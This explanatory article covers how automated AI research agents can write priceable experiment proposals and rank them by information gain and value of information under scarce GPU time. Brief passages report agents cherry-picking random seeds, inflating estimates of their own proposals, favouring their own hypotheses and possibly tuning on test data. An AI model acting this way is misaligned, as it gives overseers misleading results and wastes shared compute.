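# How an automated research agent should choose experiments when cluster time is scarce

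## Why choosing experiments has become the bottleneck

A research agent is an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. Most are large language models with access to a code editor, data and a cluster. A cluster is a group of computers full of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. In machine learning, an experiment usually means training or testing a model with one change, such as different training data or a different learning rate, and comparing its score with the unchanged model's. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run many of these experiments to decide which changes to include in their next large model. The natural unit of cost is the GPU-hour, one GPU working for one hour, which rents for roughly $2.

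An agent can think of experiments and write the code for them much faster than any cluster can run them, so someone or something has to decide which ones get the GPUs. Much of this filtering used to happen before experiments reached the queue, because people wrote all the code by hand and nobody had a free week to implement some of the ideas. When agents write the code, the labour of setting up an experiment no longer filters out those ideas.

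### From proposal to result

A research agent works in a loop. It starts with a question and any relevant earlier results, and forms a hypothesis, such as "filtering the data this way will raise the score". It then writes a proposal, which is a request to use a stated amount of compute (processor time) for a fully specified experiment. A person, a rule or another program grants or refuses the request. If the request is granted, the agent writes the code, starts the run, watches for crashes, reads the scores and revises its view of the hypothesis. That revised view shapes the next proposal.

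In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine automated research agents, each a copy of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in its own isolated computing environment. They asked all nine to work out how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. Each agent devised methods, trained a small model in runs of under two hours, and sent the model's predictions to a server that held the true answers and returned a score between 0 (no better than the weak teacher) and 1 (as good as training on correct labels). The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and could borrow each other's code. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of compute and model calls.

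The agents in this loop ran what they liked and submitted as often as they liked without approval, which was affordable because the models were tiny. Large models cost far more to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 GPUs for three to five and a half months. At $2 per GPU-hour, the smaller of those clusters costs $80,000 an hour, so the nine-agent project's entire budget would have paid for less than fifteen minutes of it.

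Few experiments need a cluster of that size, but only larger experiments can show whether a result from a small one holds at scale. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point. That was within the noise floor, the amount by which a result varies when the same experiment is repeated with a different random seed. The researchers suspect they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, and the method may still work there. A small test could also lead a laboratory to discard an idea that would have worked in a large run, because some innovations have a greater effect at larger training scales, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

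### Where the compute goes

AI companies use most of their research and development compute for something other than training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the split at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

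| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |

"Everything else" includes synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models as well as experiments at various scales, so the last column is not an experiment budget. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI built the OpenAI total from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion a year for research, the latter spread over "multiple years", which Epoch took to mean two. MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Spending is also an imperfect measure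 of computation. GPUs sit idle more often during research, while jobs fail or wait for one another, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

Even allowing for large errors in these figures, most of the spending comes from the many smaller decisions made before the big run, at companies whose budgets differ by a factor of more than twenty. The figures predate the surge in agent use during 2026, which greatly increased the number of experiments to choose from.

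### What agents do, and what people still choose

OpenAI gave the most detailed account of that surge in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It found that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, though the company's stock of compute had grown too. OpenAI called compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. It also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research. The first, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' text. That measure somewhat understates planning, because a decision takes fewer words than a program, but OpenAI also stated that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

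In November the company published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". Its agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

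These rates measure how often an agent finishes a job that a researcher has already picked, not whether the job was worth doing. The mix of tasks also changed between March and October, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Measuring an agent's skill at choosing experiments would require comparing its choices directly with those of human experts.

In interviews, OpenAI's staff criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". When they discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the company's earlier flagship model, they credited people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. These comments suggest that people may only temporarily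 be the ones choosing experiments for agents to run, and a laboratory that plans around this arrangement should expect to revisit the plan.

Running agents also costs money. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, enough to rent about fifty H100s for 24 hours. For that money, the agents do the equivalent of several extra working days of coding and analysis, and each of those days can lead to another request for GPUs.

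### "Ideas and compute" at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). One researcher reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another said that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what sticks. Both quotations are secondhand, from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article about a blog post on METR's findings, so their wording may not be exact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

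*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This appears to conflict with the claim that compute is the limit, but the most likely explanation is that the two statements concern different things. A company that keeps buying GPUs may see no overall slowdown while each of its researchers still has enough compute to test only three of ten ideas.

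A simple model shows why the choice among those ten matters more as agents improve. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from the observation that the two inputs depend on each other: without compute, researchers have no way to test their ideas, and without researchers, the GPUs have no ideas to test. Tadepalli then uses an equation by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which L is research labour, human or AI, and C is R&D compute:

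software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Suppose agents multiply labour by ten. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) tentatively infers about this figure for Anthropic, where staff informally report a factor of twelve. If compute stays fixed, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. The contribution of one additional GPU-hour is proportional to total progress divided by compute, so a GPU-hour spent on a pointless experiment would waste about 3.5 times as much progress as before.

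The equation treats every GPU-hour as equally well spent, which is misleading because labour can go into choosing and designing experiments as well as into producing more of them. If agents use their extra working time to find the three best ideas out of ten, labour partly substitutes for compute and the shortage eases. Using that time to turn ten ideas into a thousand without improving the selection mostly just lengthens the queue.

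### Four concepts and a coin

The theory of choosing experiments rests on a few concepts from probability and economics, and a coin is enough to introduce them. Suppose a box holds two coins that look alike. One is fair, and the other lands heads three times in four. Someone draws a coin at random. Before any toss, the probability that it is the biased one is 0.5. This is the **prior probability**. Then the coin comes up heads, which a biased coin does more often, and Bayes' rule gives the revised figure:

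P(biased | heads) = (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6

The result is the **posterior probability**. Tails would have lowered it to one third. A training run is much like a coin toss, because its score depends partly on luck. The hypothesis is now "the new method beats the old one" instead of "the coin is biased".

**Entropy** measures how much uncertainty is left. For a set of possibilities with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p bits. A fifty-fifty question has an entropy of 1 bit and a settled question has none. After one toss of heads the odds are 60 to 40 and the entropy is 0.97 bits, so a single toss settles very little. The formula also works for shares, and Wen and colleagues used it to track the variety of their agents' ideas by sorting each idea into one of eleven families of methods and computing the entropy of the mix. Nine agents working on nine different families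 would have an entropy of 3.2 bits, and nine agents on the same family would have zero. Agents without assigned starting directions soon crowded into a few families and made slower progress than a second team whose members each started in a different direction.

**Expected value** is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose there is a $10 prize for naming the coin correctly. A blind guess has an expected value of $5. After one toss, the better guess is right 60% of the time if the coin showed heads and 67% of the time if it showed tails. That averages out at 62.5%, or $6.25. The toss is therefore worth $1.25, which raises the expected value by a quarter, although it barely reduced the entropy. An experiment can be useful even if it reduces uncertainty very little, and it can also reduce uncertainty a lot without being useful.

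**Opportunity cost** is the value of the best alternative given up. Suppose there is a second box with the same kinds of coins and a $20 prize, but only one toss is allowed in total. A toss on the second box is worth $2.50. Using the toss on the first box gains $1.25 but gives up that $2.50, so even a free toss can be a bad choice.

The GPUs that one experiment occupies would almost always have been running another. In August 2026 OpenAI placed security restrictions on work with its Astra model, and over the following week the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. An agent evaluating a proposed experiment therefore has to consider the experiment it would displace as well as the rental bill.

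### Two ways to choose badly

An agent that ranks its own proposals can overstate their value, even without bad intent. If a hundred proposals have equal merit and the agent's estimates scatter randomly around the truth, the top-ranked proposal is the one with the largest upward error, and it gets the GPUs. Training can make this worse, because an agent rewarded for high scores or granted requests has reason to produce high estimates. Among other misbehaviour, Wen and colleagues caught agents repeatedly cherry-picking random seeds, which makes a method look better than it would on a fresh run.

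An agent can also favour its own hypotheses. The model that thinks of an idea often sets the prior for it, designs the test and interprets the outcome, and favouritism at any of these steps can persist despite the evidence. If someone is 90% sure, for no good reason, that the coin is biased, a toss of tails lowers that only to 82%. They would have bet on "biased" whichever way the coin fell, so the money spent on the toss was wasted.

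An agent that doubles every estimate still ranks its own proposals in the same order, so it does harm mainly by winning GPUs that another team or agent would have used better. Favouritism changes the ranking and is also harder to detect. If an agent overrates its own ideas by 20% and underrates an equal number of rival ideas by 20%, its estimates are correct on average, and an auditor who checks only the average will find nothing wrong.

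## Writing a proposal that can be priced and checked

Suppose an agent submits this request: "Test whether Muon beats AdamW for our next model. About 400 GPU-hours." AdamW and Muon are optimisers, the rules that training software uses to adjust a model's weights after each batch of data. AdamW has been the standard for years, and Muon is newer. The request could describe dozens of different experiments, from training two small models once each to training larger models, tuning both optimisers and repeating every run. These experiments need different amounts of GPU time and could give opposite answers, so nobody can rank the request against another.

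Before it can be ranked, a proposal needs to state the question, the rival hypotheses, and the decision that the result will change. It also needs to specify the exact interventions and controls, the number of seeds, the cluster time required, the chance of failure, a numerical forecast of the outcome, and the conditions for stopping early. If the agent omits any of these, whoever runs the experiment will have to decide it, or the agent will decide it after seeing the results.

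### How much a vague request loses

*Designing Informative Actions* (Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in a simulation of 30 research situations. In each one, a Transformer has six candidate components, its scores have changed on three or four datasets, and the agent must find which component caused the improvement. An experiment removes one or more components, each in its own set of runs, and repeats every run with 2 to 12 seeds. That makes 63 combinations of components and 11 seed counts, or 693 possible designs. The budget is 4, 6 or 8 units.

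Two models, DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B, each at two reasoning settings, proposed experiments through four forms.

| Form | What the agent fills in | Score across the four settings |
|---|---|---|
| Action name | A type of action and a reason | 13.4% |
| Target | A component to investigate and a reason | 25.0–25.4% |
| Complete design | Target, components to remove, seeds, success criterion | 53.3–76.9% |
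| Complete design with prediction | The same, plus a predicted result | 49.3–77.0% |

When a form left out the components or the seeds, a fixed program filled them in. When the form gave only an action name, the program considered four small experiments, such as removing one component and running two seeds.

The score starts from the expected information gain of each design that the request could mean, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the competing hypotheses. Arxidin and colleagues divided that gain by the design's cost, or counted zero if the design was over budget. They averaged the results and divided by the figure for the best affordable design:

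score = average of (information gain ÷ cost, or 0 if over budget) ÷ best affordable (information gain ÷ cost)

A score of 100% therefore means that the agent bought as much information per unit of cost as the budget allowed.

The action-name score was the same in all four settings because the program read only the name and discarded the reason. Asking for a longer reason that discussed components and seeds did not help. A complete design written on one line scored as well as the full version. The details have to be where the program running the experiment will use them, and a short form is enough.

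Much of the rise from 13.4% comes from the poor default experiments behind that score rather than from a gain in research skill. A design picked at random from those that fit the budget would score 44.3%. Going from 13.4% to that score accounts for about half of the improvement in the best setting and three quarters in the worst.

Adding a prediction lowered the average score by 0.8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 3.7 for Qwen, but neither change was statistically significant. The scoring program used only the components and the seeds, so the quality of the prediction did not affect the score, and the test could not detect a benefit. A prediction becomes useful later, when someone compares it with the result.

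The simulation has other limits. Nobody ran any of the proposed experiments. Arxidin and colleagues wrote the formula for what each experiment would reveal, and the true explanation was always on the agent's list. Their cost rule also favours large designs:

cost = 1 + 0.6 × components removed + 0.35 × seeds

The price of an ablation study on a cluster depends on the number of components removed multiplied by the number of seeds. In one example, removing two components one at a time with eight seeds each scored 56%, and doing the same for all six with nine seeds each scored 94%. Including the unmodified model, those designs need 24 and 63 training runs. At a fixed price per run, they would provide almost the same information for the money.

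Eighteen people with self-reported research experience also compared proposals from a separate set of 60 scenarios, and their rankings agreed fairly well with the information-per-cost measure (an average correlation of 0.73). This is weak support, because twelve of them answered their 60 questions in under ten minutes.

### Gaps in the instructions

Another agent often fills the gaps in a proposal. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), for example, the model under test only describes experiments, and a separate coding agent implements them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with incomplete instructions on 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, 19.4% when the instructions lacked context (such as which data to use), 12.5% when they lacked the goal, and 0% when they lacked the constraints.

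The result was zero because agents finished 77.5% of those tasks but broke a rule they hadn't been told about every time. Similarly, a machine learning agent might tune its method on the test data because the proposal did not forbid it. The run would still finish and produce a score, with no obvious sign of a problem.

Agents could ask questions, but in three of the four software setups they did so in only about a tenth of the incomplete runs. Huang and colleagues estimated that full answers to those questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the constraints were missing. Agents rarely ask about a rule if they do not know it exists. Making the proposer fill in every field before the run is safer than relying on the implementer to notice a gap.

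### What goes wrong when a field is blank

A proposal to test whether one optimizer is better than another should name the decision the result will inform. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon with AdamW on small language models trained on a single GPU. Muon reached a lower loss (prediction error) when both processed the same amount of data, but AdamW won when both had the same training time, because this version of Muon spent more than half of that time on its own calculations. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports another reversal, in which AdamW came out ahead after fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) once the models had seen enough pretraining data. A laboratory that wants a cheaper run should compare the optimizers at equal training time, and one that plans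 to fine-tune its model should also compare them after fine-tuning.

If the proposal doesn't specify the measure, the agent can choose the most flattering one after seeing the results. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tried 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. Vaccaro proposes a template for setting the main outcome and decision rule in advance and disclosing any pilot tests.

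Naming rival hypotheses shows which experiments cannot tell them apart. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) recommends a "differential verdict rule", which states before the run which result would support which hypothesis. If every possible result would support the agent's favoured hypothesis, the experiment is not worth running.

The list of rivals can also be too short. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), two AI models had to find the equation behind some data, and that equation had a narrow peak in a region nobody had measured yet. Both models sampled that region less often than a random search did. One used its budget to distinguish nearly identical candidate equations and missed the peak in every trial. A proposal should therefore give some probability to the possibility that none of the listed rivals is correct.

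A weak control can make a method look effective when it isn't. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned only the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, in a recipe that many optimiser papers had used as their AdamW baseline. That alone made training up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many of those papers had claimed for their new optimisers. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast on models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

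A single seed can mislead in the same way. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that its comparisons of training recipes had treated the noise as zero. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model across seeds. Two runs of an identical recipe would then differ by about 0.009 on average, and an agent could easily report that gap as an improvement. Averaging four runs of each recipe halves the expected gap. When there isn't enough cluster time for repeat runs, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests a rough substitute: measuring how much the score varies over the last few checkpoints (saved copies) of a single run.

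A proposal should give its cost as a range, because agents tend to guess low. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to estimate how many tokens, or how much money, time and storage space, they still needed to finish a task. In all 20 combinations of model and task, underestimates outnumbered overestimates. When the models gave ranges, even in the best result the range contained the true figure only half the time. *BAGEN* did not test whether agents misjudge GPU-hours as badly, but a cluster manager should compare their estimates with actual bills before trusting them.

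The chance of failure includes the chance that someone will abandon the run, as well as the chance that it will crash. On the cluster described in *SAKURAONE* (2026), 16.9% of jobs failed, but they used only 0.3% of the GPU time. Jobs that users cancelled used 73.5%. Some of those had probably already produced what their owners wanted, but long runs that are abandoned still risk wasting more GPU time than crashes do.

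Stopping conditions are valuable, but a poor one can end a good experiment. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in training, as the learning rate falls, so a rule that cancels whichever is behind at the halfway point could discard the eventual winner.

### The optimiser request, rewritten

Here is the opening request as a complete proposal. The decision concerns a planned training run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the figures are illustrative.

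| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How much GPU time does Muon save in reaching the same final loss as AdamW? |
| Rival hypotheses | The saving persists as models grow (45%); it shrinks (35%); there is none against a well-tuned AdamW (10%); none of these (10%) |
| Decision | Use Muon in the large run if it saves at least 5% at 520 million parameters, keeps at least half of its saving at 130 million, and scores no worse after fine-tuning. Otherwise keep AdamW. |
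| Interventions and controls | Change only the optimiser and its settings. Try ten settings for each at 130 million parameters and two at 520 million. Use the same data and model design, and never tune on the test data. |
| Seeds | Four per optimiser at each size, with matching starting weights and data order |
| Cost | 376 GPU-hours, plus 24 in reserve for one repeated run; hard limit 400 (about $800). 5% chance of no usable result. |
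| Outcome forecast | Saving of 12% at 130 million parameters and 7% at 520 million (80% range for the latter: −3% to 17%). 45% chance that the result favours Muon. |
| Stopping early | Stop after the 130-million stage, at about 60 GPU-hours, if Muon saves less than 5%. Stop if two Muon runs become unstable. Never stop because one optimiser is behind partway through a run. |

A reader can now check the compute estimate line by line. A run takes about 2 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 24 at the larger. Tuning uses 40 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 96 at the larger, and the main comparisons use 16 and 192. The remaining 32 GPU-hours cover fine-tuning, timing each optimiser on the large run's own code, and AdamW runs of different lengths, which show how much extra training a given gap in loss is equivalent to.

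The proposal's ten settings per optimiser are a compromise, because Muon is harder to tune than AdamW. When Akhtar and colleagues picked five settings at random, the best of them was worse than the best available setting by 1.7% for Muon and 0.4% for AdamW. With ten, the gaps fell to 0.7% and 0.1%. Giving both optimisers the same small number of attempts would therefore have favoured AdamW.

Testing two model sizes shows whether the saving shrinks as models grow, as it did for Wen, Hall and colleagues. The most probable outcome in the proposal is still that the saving persists, because in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion parameters. But 520 million parameters is far below the size of a large run, and a reviewer might reasonably ask for a larger test before approving the switch.

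The 5% threshold is a judgment about the effort and risk of changing optimisers. It equals 5,000 GPU-hours on the large run, more than twelve times as many as the test uses. A reviewer who thinks switching is riskier can raise the threshold and see how the case changes, which was impossible with the original two sentences.

Agents can keep writing proposals like this throughout a long project. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had one agent design an image-recognition model over ten weeks, using about 150 jobs and 2,400 GPU-hours. Before each experiment, the agent recorded its motivation, the relevant literature, the exact change and the budget. The agent had to keep a change if it beat the current best model and discard it otherwise, and Safdar and Saadeldin blame that rule for most of the agent's preference for small,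 safe ideas. A laboratory that wants bolder proposals may need to let the agent test a promising change in more than one experiment before having to discard it.

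## Calculating what an experiment is worth

A complete proposal includes the cluster time an experiment will use, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve it also needs an estimate of what the result will be worth. The two standard measures are expected information gain and value of information. Expected information gain measures only how much uncertainty the experiment is expected to remove. Value of information is the average improvement in a later decision, before accounting for the cluster time used. The two measures can rank the same proposals in opposite orders.

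We can calculate both for a simplified choice between Muon and AdamW. Suppose Muon either helps on the planned run of 100,000 GPU-hours or doesn't, and the laboratory thinks the probability that it helps is 0.3. Adopting Muon gains 10,000 GPU-hours if it helps and loses 6,000 if it doesn't. Keeping AdamW gains and loses nothing. A test that uses 400 GPU-hours comes out positive 80% of the time if Muon helps and 20% of the time if it doesn't. These figures are illustrative. In practice, the agent has to forecast the probabilities, and someone has to choose the payoffs.

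### Expected information gain

The statistician Dennis Lindley introduced this measure in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. It builds on Claude Shannon's work on entropy, and Lindley intended it for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The calculation compares the entropy before the experiment with the average entropy afterwards:

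expected information gain = H(prior) − Σ P(result) × H(posterior after that result)

H is entropy in bits, as in the coin example. A prior of 0.3 has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the remaining values can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

| Test result | Probability of this result | Probability that Muon helps, given the result | Entropy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.95 bits |
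| Negative | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.46 bits |

The average entropy after the experiment is 0.38 × 0.95 + 0.62 × 0.46 = 0.65 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.24 bits. A positive result would leave the laboratory slightly less certain than before, because 0.63 is closer to 0.5 than 0.3 is. The whole drop in entropy comes from the negative result, which confirms what the laboratory already believed.

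Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give an equivalent formula that starts from the result instead of the hypothesis:

expected information gain = H(result) − average H(result, if the truth were known)

Before the test, the result has an entropy of 0.96 bits. Someone who already knew whether Muon helps would still face 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the result, because the test is wrong a fifth of the time. The difference is again 0.24 bits. Calculating it this way shows why noise makes an experiment less informative. If the score depends mostly on the random seed, knowing whether Muon helps hardly reduces the uncertainty about the result, so the difference is small.

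The calculation is short here because the test has only two possible results. A training run returns a loss, which can take any value, so a program usually has to simulate many possible results and then run another simulation for each. Halving the typical error with the basic version of this method takes about eight times as much computation, compared with four times for an ordinary simulation, but this is still much less computation than a training run. A wrong model of the experiment is a more serious problem. If an agent assumes that scores vary by 0.002 between seeds when they really vary by 0.008, it will expect far too much information from a single run. Rainforth and colleagues suggest that rules of thumb may work better when nobody can build an accurate model.

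### Value of information

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the other measure in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In 1995 Chaloner and Verdinelli, in *Bayesian Experimental Design*, put its general formula at the centre of their review of the field. For each possible result, work out which action would then be best and what it would yield on average. Weight those yields by the probabilities of the results, add them up, and subtract what the best action would yield without the experiment:

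value of information = Σ P(result) × (expected payoff of the best action after that result) − (expected payoff of the best action now)

Without a test, adopting Muon has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 10,000 − 0.7 × 6,000 = −1,200 GPU-hours. The laboratory therefore keeps AdamW, which has a payoff of zero. Adoption breaks even when the probability that Muon helps is 0.375.

A positive result raises that probability to 0.63, well above the break-even point, so the laboratory would adopt. A negative result lowers it to 0.10, and the laboratory would keep AdamW, as it would have done anyway. Only the positive result changes the decision:

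value of the test = 0.3 × 0.8 × 10,000 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 6,000 = 2,400 − 840 = 1,560 GPU-hours

Running the test leaves the laboratory 1,160 GPU-hours better off on average, after subtracting the 400 GPU-hours the test uses. All of this value comes from the result that increased the entropy.

*The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) distinguishes this expected value, which should exceed the cost before anyone buys the data, from the value that the data turn out to have. For this test, the two are never equal. The test has a 24% chance of gaining 10,000 GPU-hours, a 14% chance of losing 6,000, and a 62% chance of changing nothing. If it leads to a loss, the reviewer who approved it did not necessarily make a mistake.

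#### The ceiling set by perfect information

In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard used the example of a construction company bidding for a government contract that goes to the lowest bidder. *The Fair Price to Pay a Spy* (2016) retells the example and repeats Howard's question of how much, leaving law and morals aside, the company should pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid. Suppose the company's own costs could be anything from zero to $1 million and the lowest rival bid anything from zero to $2 million, with every value equally likely. Without the spy, the company's best bid is $1.25 million, for an average profit of about $281,000. If it knew the lowest rival bid, it could bid just below that amount whenever the amount was above its own expected costs of $500,000. Its average profit would double, so the spy's report is worth up to about $281,000.

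Learning the rival bid would be worth 27 times as much to the company as learning its own costs exactly, which would be worth only about $10,000. Yet the two facts contain almost the same amount of information, about 11 bits for the bid and 10 for the costs when both are measured to the nearest thousand dollars.

A perfect test of the optimiser would lead the laboratory to adopt Muon in exactly the 30% of cases where it helps. That would be worth 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000 GPU-hours, and no real test of the same question can be worth more. This limit depends only on the prior and the payoffs, so a reviewer can reject a proposal that needs 3,500 GPU-hours before reading how the test works.

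### Informative tests that are worth nothing

Suppose a test that uses less cluster time comes out positive 55% of the time if Muon helps and 45% of the time if it doesn't. A positive result raises the probability that Muon helps from 0.30 to 0.34, which is still below the break-even point of 0.375. The laboratory would keep AdamW whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing even if it uses no cluster time.

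That test supplies only 0.006 bits, but a much more informative one can be equally useless.

| Positive if Muon helps | Positive if it doesn't | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.24 bits | 1,560 GPU-hours |
| 100% | 75% | 0.10 bits | 0 |
| 20% | 5% | 0.04 bits | 390 GPU-hours |
| 55% | 45% | 0.006 bits | 0 |

The test with rates of 100% and 75% never misses a good optimiser, so a negative result proves that Muon doesn't help. But the laboratory was not planning to adopt Muon, and a positive result raises the probability that it helps only to 0.36. Neither result would change the decision, so the test is worthless. The test with rates of 20% and 5% usually misses a good optimiser, but a positive result gives the laboratory good reason to switch. If both tests took the same cluster time, an agent that ranks proposals by information gain would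 pick the first.

An experiment can be worth nothing even if it fully answers its question. Suppose Muon is equally likely to make a network's weights larger or smaller, and one experiment would settle which. That experiment would provide one bit of information, more than four times as much as the optimiser test. But if the laboratory would choose the same optimiser either way and has no other use for the answer, the experiment's value is zero.

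Experiments that are worthless alone can be valuable together. One run of the 55/45 test is worth nothing, but two independent runs are worth 57 GPU-hours, because if both are positive, the probability that Muon helps rises to 0.39 and the laboratory should adopt it. An agent should value all the planned seeds as one experiment, because valuing them one at a time could lead it to reject them all.

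The value of a test also depends on what the laboratory would do without it. If the prior is 0.5 instead of 0.3, adopting Muon has an expected gain of 2,000 GPU-hours, so the laboratory would adopt it without a test. The 80/20 test can now help only by preventing a bad adoption. It comes out negative half the time, and adopting Muon after that result would lose 2,800 GPU-hours on average, so the test is worth 1,400 GPU-hours. This is less than it was worth at a prior of 0.3, even though the laboratory is now more uncertain and the test is more informative.

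| Prior that Muon helps | Best choice without a test | Perfect information | Value of the 80/20 test | Its information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Keep AdamW | 1,000 | 0 | 0.10 bits |
| 0.3 | Keep AdamW | 3,000 | 1,560 | 0.24 bits |
| 0.375 | Either | 3,750 | 2,250 | 0.26 bits |
| 0.5 | Adopt Muon | 3,000 | 1,400 | 0.28 bits |
| 0.75 | Adopt Muon | 1,500 | 0 | 0.21 bits |

The test is most valuable when the prior is at the break-even point, where the laboratory has no reason to prefer either option. It is worth nothing when the prior is below about 0.13 or above about 0.71, because no single result could change the decision. A proposal should therefore state what the laboratory will do if the experiment never runs. If the agent is wrong about this default, it will miscalculate the experiment's value even if its probabilities are correct.

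### Which measure to use

According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), José Bernardo gave a decision-theoretic justification for information gain in 1979. Lindley's original argument for it did not come from decision theory. The link between the measures is easiest to see when the decision is which probability to report. Suppose the laboratory must state how likely it is that Muon helps, and its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Its average score is −0.88 without the test and −0.65 with it. The improvement of 0.24 equals the expected information gain.

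*Action-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) proves a more general version of this result. Under mild conditions, minimising a standard measure of uncertainty is the same as choosing the best experiment for at least one decision problem. Entropy corresponds to the logarithmic score, and variance corresponds to estimating a number with a penalty for squared error. In economics, *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) similarly defines a measure of information as valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem.

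An agent that maximises information gain is therefore using a particular set of payoffs, the logarithmic score, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Under that score, any change in the probability that Muon helps can affect the result, whereas the laboratory's actual payoffs depend on whether the probability ends up above or below 0.375. Rossa and colleagues argue for stating the real task and its losses directly and choosing experiments to suit them.

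*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (Go, Qian and Yoon, 2026) tested this approach on locating a source, managing an epidemic and controlling drug doses. Designing for the decision revealed a much wider range of nearly optimal experiments than designing for information did. This gives the agent a better chance of finding an experiment that needs little cluster time and serves the decision almost as well as the best one.

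#### When information gain is the better guide

Value of information counts only the decisions that someone has listed. Basic research often has none, in which case the formula gives every experiment a value of zero. Yet an experiment on why large models sometimes become unstable during training might inform twenty later choices that nobody can yet describe. Information gain at least separates the experiments that could answer the question from those that couldn't.

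It has worked well in that role. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam chose experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses, ran them itself and updated the hypotheses' probabilities, all without anyone having to specify what a gene was worth.

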